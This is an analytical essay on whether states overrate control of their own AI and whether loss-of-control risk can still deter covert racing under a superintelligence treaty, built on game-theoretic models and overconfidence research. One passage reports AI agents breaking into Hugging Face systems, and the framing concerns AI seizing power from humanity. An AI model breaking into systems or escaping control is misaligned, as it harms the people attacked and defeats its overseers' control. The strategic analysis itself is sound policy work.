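# Do states overrate their control of their own AI, and does that defeat loss-of-control risk as a deterrent to covert racing?

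## What the claim is and what it depends on

Suppose that two rival states have agreed not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Inspectors count chips and visit data centres. A few years later, officials in one state consider a secret project, with a hidden cluster of chips, a small team and a plan to finish before the other side notices. One obvious reason to drop the idea is that the inspectors might find the project. Another, which would hold even without inspections, is that the officials might lose control of the system, and it would then be as dangerous to them as to anyone else.

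The loss-of-control deterrent is the restraint a state shows because it fears losing control of its own AI. If it works, an agreement on superintelligence partly enforces itself. The objection is that this fear depends on what states believe about the risk. Governments and AI developers may think they can control their own systems but that their rivals' systems are dangerous, and a state that thinks so could cheat without much fear, however great the actual danger.

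*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one such agreement, which would halt AI progress before anyone builds systems able to automate AI research, with obligations that increase in stages from present conditions. Its main purpose is to prevent AI from taking power from humanity, but according to the proposal, states could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or geopolitical instability. These reasons help to attract signatories, but a government that signed to protect jobs may never have feared losing control of its own AI, in which case that fear would not deter it from cheating.

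### What tempts a state to cheat, and what could go wrong

Covert racing is secretly developing advanced AI in breach of an agreement to restrain it. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In the usual account, AI able to do most human work would speed up research and economic growth, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would become military superiority. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) adds two conditions. The military gain has to come suddenly, because rivals would match or interrupt a gradual one, and it has to undermine the nuclear forces with which a rival could otherwise retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to succeed would get so far ahead, but officials who expect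 such a lead would still have a motive to cheat.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a slightly wider definition that includes people passively ceding control to AI systems with no clear way of getting it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. For example, OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time when they broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but the government above it still governed. The deterrent concerns loss of control at the highest level, where nobody in the state can stop the system.

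Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing itself implies that losing control of the AI would harm the state that built it. Officials who expect a decisive advantage expect a system that can overwhelm the armed forces of any great power, including their own. If they lose control of it, they face the threat they had meant for their rival. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that seeking a decisive advantage makes it more likely as well as more damaging. A lead of that size requires AI to improve extremely fast near the end of the race, perhaps because AI systems are doing the research, and control methods that worked on one generation may fail on a much stronger one before anyone has time to develop new ones.

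A state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone else as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states that choose between racing and pausing. Loss of control harms both states equally, and the harm to each can be greater than the value of a safe win to the winner. The preprint calls this a "public cost" and contrasts it with the threat from nuclear weapons.

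A state that loses control of a superintelligence suffers the full damage itself, even if the rest of the world suffers too. Some people conclude that states will disregard the danger because it is shared. *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the whole world shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, so the rational move is to ignore the risk and race. That reasoning fits a factory owner, who can ignore the smoke from the chimney because most of it drifts over other people, better than it fits a state. The argument is stronger when the rival is sure to race anyway, because holding back then does not remove the danger, but an agreement is meant to change the expectation that the rival will race.

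### How a danger can deter when no inspector does

Treaties usually deter cheating through detection and punishment. A state considering a covert project weighs the gain against the chance of being caught and the penalty, and secrecy makes detection less likely. But secrecy does not reduce the risk of losing control of the project, and may increase it, because a hidden team cannot easily ask outsiders to check its safety work.

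Writers on AI and security often use "deterrence" to mean something other than the fear of losing control of one's own AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which states sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. That threat applies only to projects that a rival has detected, or that the builder expects a rival to detect. Katzke and Futerman think detection is likely, given the energy, supply chains and researchers such a project would need. If they are right, inspectors and spies do the most to prevent covert racing, and the risk of losing control is left to deter projects that escape detection and officials who wrongly believe that theirs will.

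Game theory shows how the fear of losing control changes a state's incentives. Many advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race together. In such a game, a promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view but illustrate it with payoffs, of which only the order matters. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

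The lone racer's payoff of 4 shrinks as the risk of losing control grows. Once it drops below 3, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint provided the other also restrains itself. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that once both sides are sure the other will comply with a treaty, neither has an incentive to cheat, and strictly speaking the treaty needs no enforcement. The post acknowledges that making both sides sure is the hard part. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is too hard without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and keep racing.

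### Perceived risk and actual risk

Officials can weigh only the perceived risk, which is the probability they assign to losing control. The actual risk is the true probability that the project will lose control. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the difference with an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence. It is 90% confident of controlling the system, so it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. Because 10% is lower than 20%, a state that puts its own survival first would build the system.

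Suppose a credible agreement cuts the expected chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%. Building, with an estimated 10% chance of losing control, is now the more dangerous course, and the United States holds back. If its engineers then persuade the president that the chance of losing control is only 3%, building looks safer again, although nothing about the system has changed. (This calculation leaves out the gains from winning, which would strengthen the case for building.) Because the decision depends on estimated risk, it would be the same whether the actual risk were one in a hundred or one in two.

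Roussel and colleagues accept the general point that players act on their perception and not on reality, but their model does not yet include it. They treat the cost of losing control as an objective quantity and leave beliefs that differ between the two states to future work. They also fix the probability of catastrophe for a racing state at 15%, based on surveys of experts, and let the cost vary. A state could lose its fear of an accident by thinking it unlikely or by thinking it survivable, and overconfidence in its own control is mainly a mistake about likelihood.

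It is hard to show that states overrate their control, because nobody knows the actual risk of losing it. The *Singapore Consensus* records that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable probability at three in a million, calculations put the real risk below that, and the test went ahead. Those physicists also acted on perceived risk, but they could base it on a calculation. Officials considering a secret AI project would have to rely on expert opinion, tests on weaker systems and the assurances of the people who want to build it.

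### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the claim that overconfidence defeats the deterrent runs as follows.

1. The loss-of-control deterrent works through the would-be racer's own estimate of the danger.
2. States underestimate the risk of losing control in their own projects.
3. They rate their rivals' projects as riskier than their own.
4. The error is large enough to change the decision.
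5. So the deterrent fails.

Premise 1 is close to definitional, since a danger cannot deter someone who does not believe in it, and game theory gives the premise an exact form. Premise 4 is mathematical. For any given stakes, there is some level of perceived risk above which cheating stops being worthwhile, and the question is whether the error moves a state's perceived risk across that level.

Premises 2 and 3 come from psychological research on two biases. Optimism bias is expecting better outcomes for oneself than the evidence or other people's outcomes warrant, and the illusion of control is overestimating one's influence over an outcome. This research is mostly on individuals, whereas a government has advisers, rival ministries and intelligence agencies that might correct a leader's optimism or feed it. Whether states make the same errors is therefore also a historical question, and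 past wars and weapons programmes are more direct evidence than laboratory experiments.

Under premise 4, overconfidence defeats the deterrent only when the evidence warrants a risk estimate above the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile and the state's own estimate is below that level. Suppose the level is 10%. A state that believes the risk is 20% when the evidence warrants 60% would still not cheat, while a state that believes it is 8% when the evidence warrants 12% would, despite its much smaller error. If the evidence warrants only 5%, a state that estimated the risk correctly would cheat too, so overconfidence would not be the cause.

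The belief that a rival's project is riskier than one's own has a different role. I will not assume that this belief is always mistaken.

A state's belief that its own AI is easier to control than its rival's (the asymmetry) does not change how risky the state thinks its own project is. It does make restraint look more dangerous, because a rival that cheats might cause the catastrophe. Its effect therefore depends on how strongly the state suspects the rival of cheating. The asymmetry is also easier to check than premise 2. If two states each hold this belief about the other, at least one of them is wrong, and an observer can know that without knowing the actual risk of either project. This does not show that either state underestimates its own risk, since both might overestimate the risk from their own AI and overestimate the risk from the other's even more.

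Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and warn that such complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk of AI escaping control. A government like that would underrate its rival's risk along with its own, so premise 2 would be true and premise 3 false.

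### Three beliefs that sound alike

People who argue for building superintelligence first tend to run together three beliefs with quite different consequences for the deterrent.

"We can control ours" is a belief about how likely a state is to lose control of its own AI project. Of the three beliefs, only this one directly removes the fear of losing control.

"We can control ours better than they can control theirs" is a comparison, so an official can believe it while putting the chance of losing control at 30% for the home project and 60% for the rival's, and still be frightened by the 30%. The comparison is a reason to build only when the rival seems likely to build too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in 2024, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that a healthy American lead "gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could use part of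 it to work on safety. One can accept this argument without believing that American systems are already safe.

"It would be worse if they won" assumes that the rival keeps control of its AI and then uses its power badly, so it does not depend on how hard control is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Someone can believe this and still judge the danger of an American project accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Such officials would cheat despite knowing the risk, so a more accurate estimate of it might not stop them.

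The last two beliefs are also in tension. The more certain an official is that the rival cannot control its system, the less reason the official has to fear the rival's victory, because if the rival loses control, nobody wins. An official who fears both outcomes has to divide the probability between them, as Katzke and Futerman do with the 20% in their example. The United States in that example also treats the two outcomes as equally bad, but not everyone has shared that judgement. Compton, who was working on the bomb against Nazi Germany, said of the chance of igniting the atmosphere that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

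## When fear of losing control stops a covert racer

A state keeps an agreement out of fear of losing control when it expects cheating to leave it worse off than restraint would. Researchers who model the AI race have reached similar conclusions about when that happens. But their models usually give both sides the same estimate of the danger and assume it is correct, so they can't represent a state that overrates its own control. Studying that mistake requires a model in which each state has its own estimate.

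### How danger changes the game

The simplest version comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from loss of control, but also from misuse of the technology and instability between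 great powers.

If one country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises the other's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and accelerating costs c. If the gain exceeds the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost exceeds the gain, both countries do best at the baseline, provided each expects the other to stay there. For example, with the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a cost of 3 would deter a country from accelerating but a cost of 1 would not.

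The calculation changes if the other country is already accelerating. Both countries then bear the loss c whatever the first one does, so the first can match its rival's speed for the same gain without adding to that loss. Raising c can therefore make mutual restraint stable, but no value of c makes restraint the best reply to a rival that races.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and therefore the same perceptions. They list this as a limitation, since two governments could judge the same evidence differently, which would change their choices. Their policy advice also relies on this assumption, because they expect incentives to favour cooperation if the United States and China both conclude that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. If only one of them concludes this, the other still has a reason to accelerate.

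Katzke and Futerman reach a similar result by accepting the premises of people who want to race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, because 10 is better than 2. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

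They put the lone racer's payoff so low for three reasons. The rival might attack the project, the state might lose control of the system, and whoever commands the system might use it to seize power at home. A state that is overconfident about control leaves only the second danger out of its calculation. Secrecy also reduces the risk of attack while it lasts, but it doesn't reduce the danger of a coup and may well increase it.

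Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are rational and well informed. By this they mean that states understand the strategic implications of superintelligence, above all the military advantage it could bring, because a state unaware of that advantage would have no motive to race. But a government can understand the advantage and still misjudge its chances of controlling the system. The American government in their example, which is 90% sure of control, may be making this mistake. They don't settle whether the 90% is right, and their argument doesn't require them to.

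*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an older model that much later work builds on. It starts with the race already under way, and each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety. The highest score wins, and the winner's level of safety determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. After a disaster every team gets 0, so a disaster can never be worse for a team than coming away with nothing. Each team knows the risk it is running but may not know how capable the others are. Roussel and colleagues credit *Racing to the Precipice* with showing that teams skimp more on safety when they know too much about each other's progress.

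### Which state is more tempted

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the catastrophe can be worse than any strategic loss, and one state can lead. They measure the harm from losing control against the value of a safe win, set at 1. Racing is faster but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They ask how bad the catastrophe has to be before a state pauses, and sort the answers into four "strategic worlds".

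Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states when the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. If its rival pauses, a state will pause too once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If its rival races, the threshold is about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it believes the other will (Trust).

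The remaining world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The leader then pauses, even if its rival races, once the harm from catastrophe reaches about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until the harm reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader is careful and the laggard cuts corners to overtake it.

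The laggard is harder to deter because a pause in this model is a temporary halt for safety work, after which one of the two states still builds the system. The leader expects to win and has little reason to hurry, while the laggard expects to lose unless it breaks the pause. An agreement that ruled out superintelligence permanently would not favour the leader in this way, though a trailing state might still see a secret project as its only chance.

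Both states in the model know that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, but one can put a mistaken belief into the formula by hand. Suppose a state thinks the risk is 5%, while the speed it gains from racing stays the same. At equal capabilities, how bad losing control must look for that state to keep to a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to about 6.8, a more than fourfold increase.

### Ignorance about the rival

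Economists have studied several kinds of ignorance in races of this sort, mostly ignorance about the other player. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms know how the risk rises, but neither knows whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. Suppose each would rather stop if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria.

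The two economists call the type that never stops "crazy", but a firm that believed it could control its system might behave the same way. Its rival would see only that it had not stopped. The model can thus represent one state's overconfidence as distrust by the other, and enough distrust produces the race even if the distrustful state judges the danger correctly.

A later paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), comes closer to modeling covert racing. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. If firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, restraint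 is harder to sustain, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In that version, though, the hidden capabilities produce neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them. This fits a company with an unreleased product better than a state with a secret superintelligence project, which could lose control earlier, during training or testing. Its officials would have reason to be afraid from an early stage, so the paper probably understates how much the fear of an accident could restrain a covert racer who felt it.

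In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study how incomplete information affects investment in safety, but according to Fudenberg and Koh, that information concerns the players' capabilities. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Breakthrough weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse, but adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. In the summary, Root attributes that change to the risks themselves and does not list differences between the two countries' estimates of them as a factor.

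### A model with two estimates

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out detection, penalties and sabotage.

Two states have agreed not to build superintelligence, and if both comply, each gets 0. If one state builds it and keeps control, that state gains W and its rival loses L. If the builder loses control, both states lose D. A state estimates the risk of losing control as p for its own project and q for its rival's. The calculation uses these estimates, not the actual risks.

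If the state's own system arrives first, its expected payoff is

U = (1 − p)W − pD.

If the rival's system arrives first, the state's expected payoff is

V = −(1 − q)L − qD.

Suppose the state is sure that its rival is complying. Cheating is then worth U and restraint is worth 0, so cheating pays when (1 − p)W is greater than pD. Rearranging gives

p < W/(W + D).

The LessWrong post that treats the AI race as a stag hunt gives the same threshold, using one probability for both sides. The chance that the secret project never produces a working system doesn't change the threshold, because it brings U closer to 0 without changing its sign, as long as the project's own cost is small relative to the stakes.

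Neither L nor q appears in the threshold, because a state that is certain of its rival's compliance has no reason to consider how bad a rival victory would be or how careless the rival's engineers are. Those beliefs matter once it suspects that the rival is also racing. Assume for now that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and that the first system determines the outcome. Against a racing rival, the state then expects the average of U and V if it races and V if it holds back, so racing is better when U is greater than V.

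A state will usually be unsure whether its rival is complying or cheating. Let r be the probability it gives to compliance. Holding back is worth (1 − r)V, and cheating is worth rU + (1 − r)(U + V)/2. When V < U < 0, holding back is better if r is above (U − V)/(−U − V). The last column of the table shows this minimum level of trust, with W and L equal to 1 in every row.

| p (own risk) | q (rival's risk) | D | U | V | Both race | Game as this state sees it | Trust needed to hold back |
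|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9 | −2 | −3.4 | −2.7 | Stag hunt | 26% |
| 12% | 30% | 9 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −1.8 | Stag hunt | 89% |
| 7.5% | 30% | 9 | 0.25 | −3.4 | −1.575 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 30% | 30% | 99 | −29 | −30.4 | −29.7 | Stag hunt | 2% |
| 7.5% | 30% | 99 | −6.5 | −30.4 | −18.45 | Stag hunt | 65% |

When D is 9, the threshold is 10%. A state that puts both risks at 30% expects to lose 2 by cheating if its rival complies. Fear of losing control therefore deters it, as supporters of this deterrent hope, even if it thinks the rival is fairly unlikely to comply.

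Suppose the state lowers its risk estimate for its own project to 7.5% and leaves the other estimate unchanged. It still wants the agreement, because mutual restraint is worth 0 to it and a mutual race is worth −1.575. But cheating on a rival that complies is worth 0.25, so it cheats. Its officials could sincerely argue for the pact, sign it and start a secret project in the same month without contradicting themselves. If the evidence warranted an estimate of 30%, the expected result of cheating would be a loss of 2 rather than the gain of 0.25 they expected.

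If D were 99, the threshold would fall to 1%, and the same optimist would not cheat on a rival it trusted. A state whose evidence warrants a risk estimate of 30% would then have to put the risk below 1% to cheat, whereas with D at 9 it would only have to put it just under 10%. Whether overconfidence defeats the deterrent therefore depends at least as much on how bad the state considers the catastrophe as on how far it underestimates the risk.

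In the second row, a state that puts its own risk at 12% is above the threshold and would not cheat on a rival it fully trusted. But to hold back, it needs to be 89% sure that the rival is complying, while the more frightened state in the first row needs to be only 26% sure. Few governments are 89% sure of anything a rival might do in secret. A state that is optimistic about control can therefore be too cautious to cheat for gain but still quick to cheat out of suspicion, and in practice that could be the more common way for the deterrent to fail.

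Most of this effect comes from the state's confidence in itself. If it put the rival's risk at 12% too, it would still need to be 81% sure. Rating the two risks differently raises that figure to 89%.

The asymmetry matters more when the catastrophe is very large. If both risks are equal, raising D pushes the trust a state needs towards zero, as the fourth row shows. That agrees with Katzke and Futerman's argument that the danger itself makes imperfect verification good enough. If the state thinks its own project is safer than the rival's, the trust it needs never falls below (q − p)/(q + p), however large D becomes. That floor is 60% for a state that puts the risk at 7.5% for its own project and 30% for the rival's. A larger catastrophe makes the state fear the rival's project as well as its own, and if it thinks the rival's is four times as risky, it sees finishing first as a way to reduce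 the danger.

One overconfident state is enough to spoil an agreement. Suppose a realist state, which puts each side's risk of losing control at 30%, has a pact with an optimist that puts its own risk at 7.5%. The realist would hold back if it expected the optimist to comply. Once it learns the optimist's estimate, it can infer that the optimist will cheat, and its best response is then to race, even though it has judged the danger correctly.

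### Racing with full knowledge of the danger

The realist's predicament is general. When p and q are equal, the difference between U and V is (1 − p)(W + L), which doesn't depend on D. The difference is positive for any risk short of certainty, so a state whose rival is already racing should race too, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. If a state puts both risks at 90% and D at 9, it expects −8.2 from holding back while its rival races and −8.1 from racing too. Both states know they would be far better off with 0, but each still does slightly better by racing.

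A company that faces a large and uncertain loss usually benefits from waiting until it knows more. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a state in a winner-takes-all race gains nothing by waiting, because its rival's accident would ruin it as thoroughly as its own. The cost of catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", a state would deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. A bigger catastrophe widens this region, because it makes deployment worse without making anyone delay.

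Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that a large enough danger makes cooperation stable. The two results are compatible, and Tan explains why. Their RAND model describes the moment before the race, when each country can still choose to cooperate, while Tan's describes a race in progress, in which the rival is already accelerating. To each government, a working agreement resembles the moment before the race until it concludes that the other side has broken the agreement, which it may do on thin evidence.

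The cancellation also requires the state's own risk of losing control to equal the rival's. A state that puts its own risk at 30% and the rival's at 10%, with D at 9, expects −1.8 if the rival wins and −2 if it wins itself. It should stay out of the race and hope the rival wins. Governments seldom talk this way, but a danger to everyone can still deter a state that trusts the rival's engineers more than its own.

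D also does not cancel if an accident hurts the builder much more than the bystander. With both risks at 30% and D at 9, a state does better to hold back against a racing rival if the rival's accident would do it less than about 48% of the damage that its own would. That might be true of an AI that wrecked its home country's power grids and banks before anyone stopped it. Tan's assumption is reasonable for a superintelligence that nobody could stop, because it would not hurt the builder much more than the bystander.

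Tan calculates that a penalty of twice D would close the suicide region if it fell on the builder alone, because it then wouldn't cancel out of the algebra. Giving the loser a share of the prize would also close the region, by making second place bearable. Tan concedes that the weak point is enforcing the penalty after an existential disaster.

The Lowy Institute commentary applies the same idea to Washington and Beijing. It argues that both governments understand the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because each is more afraid that the other will get there first. Nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might take that risk if the prize were the world and the alternative were "guaranteed defeat".

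That alternative is guaranteed only if the rival is certain to race. In the illustrative model, a state that puts both risks at 50%, with D at 9, expects −4.5 from joining a race and −5 from staying out, so the commentary is right that it would join. If the rival complies, the same state expects −4 from cheating and 0 from restraint. It should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the rival is complying. The commentary's conclusion that deterrence has failed holds when each government is already nearly sure that the other will race.

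Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar temptation with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which in the model means that L is very large. With both risks at 30%, W at 1 and D at 9, raising L from 1 to 10 raises the trust a state needs from 26% to 66%. So officials who dread a rival's victory need much better evidence that the rival is complying. Given that evidence, they too would hold back, because L does not affect the decision to cheat on a rival that complies.

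The harder case is an official who sees victory as permanent safety from the enemy, and therefore considers W as good as the catastrophe is bad. The threshold is then 50%, and a correct estimate of 30% would not stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control is likely if people hand AI research over entirely to AI systems and let it run at full speed. They also write that, without coordination, whether states take this step depends on how likely they think losing control is. The estimate is therefore decisive for officials with ordinary fears, but matters much less for those who would go ahead at almost any estimate.

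### If the first system does not settle everything

The calculations so far assume that the first system to arrive decides the outcome. Roussel and colleagues assume this too, but note that the loser of a race might still build its own system, which would affect both the states' choices and the total risk.

Suppose the slower project carries on, and an uncontrolled system brings catastrophe whether it arrives first or second. Joining the race then adds a second danger, whereas in the earlier case it replaced the rival's danger with the state's own. If each project has a 30% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 51%. With D at 9 and the rival racing, joining has an expected payoff of −4.59, and staying out has one of −3.4. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the state doesn't need to trust its rival to hold back.

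On this assumption q no longer affects the choice, because the danger from the rival's project exists whether or not the state joins the race. Any asymmetry between the state's views of the two projects therefore can't weaken the deterrent, which depends entirely on how the state judges its own. When W and L are equal, joining is worthwhile only if p is below L/D, which is 11% here. The optimist, who puts p at 7.5%, still cheats on a rival that complies and still joins a race already under way.

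The better assumption depends on the size of the prize. A decisive strategic advantage would let the winner stop the loser's unfinished project, so someone who expects the winner to dominate should also expect the first system to decide the outcome. Someone who thinks the loser could carry on should doubt that winning is worth so much. If W is only 0.2, with D still at 9, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the optimist at 7.5% keeps the pact if it trusts its rival.

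Several of the modellers think the prize may be smaller than racers suppose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may overestimate the upside of racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the country in second place might benefit from the leader's efforts, which could reverse the advantage. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, cutting the winner's advantage by 30% halves the cost at which two equal states would keep to a pause, from about 1.6 to about 0.8. Overrating the prize therefore pushes officials toward racing, as overrating their control does, and the two errors add up.

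### Whether leaders count the catastrophe at all

Every threshold in the model depends on D, which measures how much the people making the decision would mind a catastrophe. If they think it as bad as victory is good, cheating on a trusted rival is worthwhile at any risk below 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if they think it 9 times as bad, and to 1% if they think it 99 times as bad. Someone who counted human extinction as the loss of the entire future would put the ratio much higher, but might also put an enormous value on deciding what that future looked like.

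The political scientist Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, argues that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity also threatens every state's survival. If states really put survival first, it is odd that they don't do more about such threats. Katzke and Futerman answer that a state may believe that dealing with the shared threat would expose it to a more likely threat from a rival. In their account, states count extinction and total subjection to an enemy as equally bad, so the deaths of everyone outside the country add nothing to D. But these states also want security more than conquest, so they have little to gain by cheating if the rival is keeping the agreement. W is then small, which keeps the threshold low even though D is modest.

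Leaders' interests can differ from their states'. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also competes for re-election on a four-year cycle, and that its short-term moves to win can conflict with the country's long-term interest. A leader might also be unhappy with the result of mutual restraint. If that result is worth R instead of 0, the leader would cheat at any perceived risk below (W − R)/(W + D). With W at 1 and D at 9, a leader who expects to lose power or a war if nothing changes, and so puts R at −1, would cheat at any perceived risk below 20%, compared with 10% for a leader who can accept the status quo and puts R at 0.

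The developers who would build the system may count even less of the damage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, disaster hurts the firms only by ending their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society. A government that relied on such firms for advice would be getting it from people with a smaller D than its citizens have.

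Roussel and colleagues are fairly hopeful because they think people see losing control as increasingly harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but weaker evidence about the views of the few officials who would decide on a secret project. It also doesn't separate people who think an accident has become more likely from people who think it would be worse.

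Whether better information could help depends on that difference. Suppose one leader believes the risk is 7.5% when the evidence warrants 30%, and thinks catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, which puts the threshold at 10%. Another leader correctly believes the risk is 30% but thinks catastrophe is only twice as bad, which puts the threshold at 33%. Both would cheat on a rival that kept its word, and from outside the two decisions would look the same. A convincing demonstration that the risk was 30% would stop only the leader who had underestimated it.

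## Optimism bias, illusion of control and overconfidence in experiments

The optimist in the model above puts the risk of losing control at 7.5% when the evidence warrants 30%. Psychologists have studied errors like this since the 1970s, mostly by asking students about lotteries, illnesses and quiz scores. Their experiments give some support to premise 2, that states underestimate the risk in their own projects, if controlling a superintelligence is harder than officials expected. But when a task is harder than expected, people also tend to rank themselves below others, which counts against premise 3, that states rate their rivals' projects as riskier than their own.

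### Optimism, control and three kinds of overconfidence

Optimism bias is overestimating the chance of a good outcome, while the illusion of control is overestimating one's influence over the outcome. An official who wrongly believes that AI systems are docile by nature has an optimism bias. An official who thinks they are dangerous, but wrongly believes the country's engineers can contain them, has an illusion of control. Both underestimate the risk, but different evidence would correct them. Proof that AI systems resist being shut down might change the first official's mind, while the second would need to see the engineers fail.

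Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers use "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking too highly of one's own ability, performance, level of control or chance of success. A student who thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly when she answered three has overestimated her score. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others, as when she thinks she came top of a class in which half the students beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, people may give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, but the ranges contain it less than 90% of the time.

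About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, though psychologists have also studied overplacement under other names, such as the better-than-average effect. Researchers have often assumed that all three errors have the same cause, in which case evidence for one would be evidence for the others. Premise 2 is about overestimation, while premise 3 is about a comparison, which is overplacement if it is wrong. If the errors have different causes, each premise needs its own evidence.

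### Lottery tickets

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) named the effect and defined it as expecting a higher chance of success than the objective odds warrant. Langer predicted that people would feel too confident in games of chance that resembled games of skill, so in one study she had people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. In her best-known study, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people given a ticket at random asked for $1.96.

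Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of Langer's six studies, in which some participants received the details of their lottery ticket over several days and others received them all at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered both groups a ticket in a different lottery with an obviously better chance of winning. Of those who had received the details gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

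Later experiments seemed to confirm the effect. Moore and Healy cite Presson and Benassi's 1996 meta-analysis, among other reviews, for the finding that people overestimate their control mostly when they have little of it. A later meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, reports an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If scores are normally distributed, the average person in a condition designed to produce the illusion scored higher than about 73% of the comparison group.

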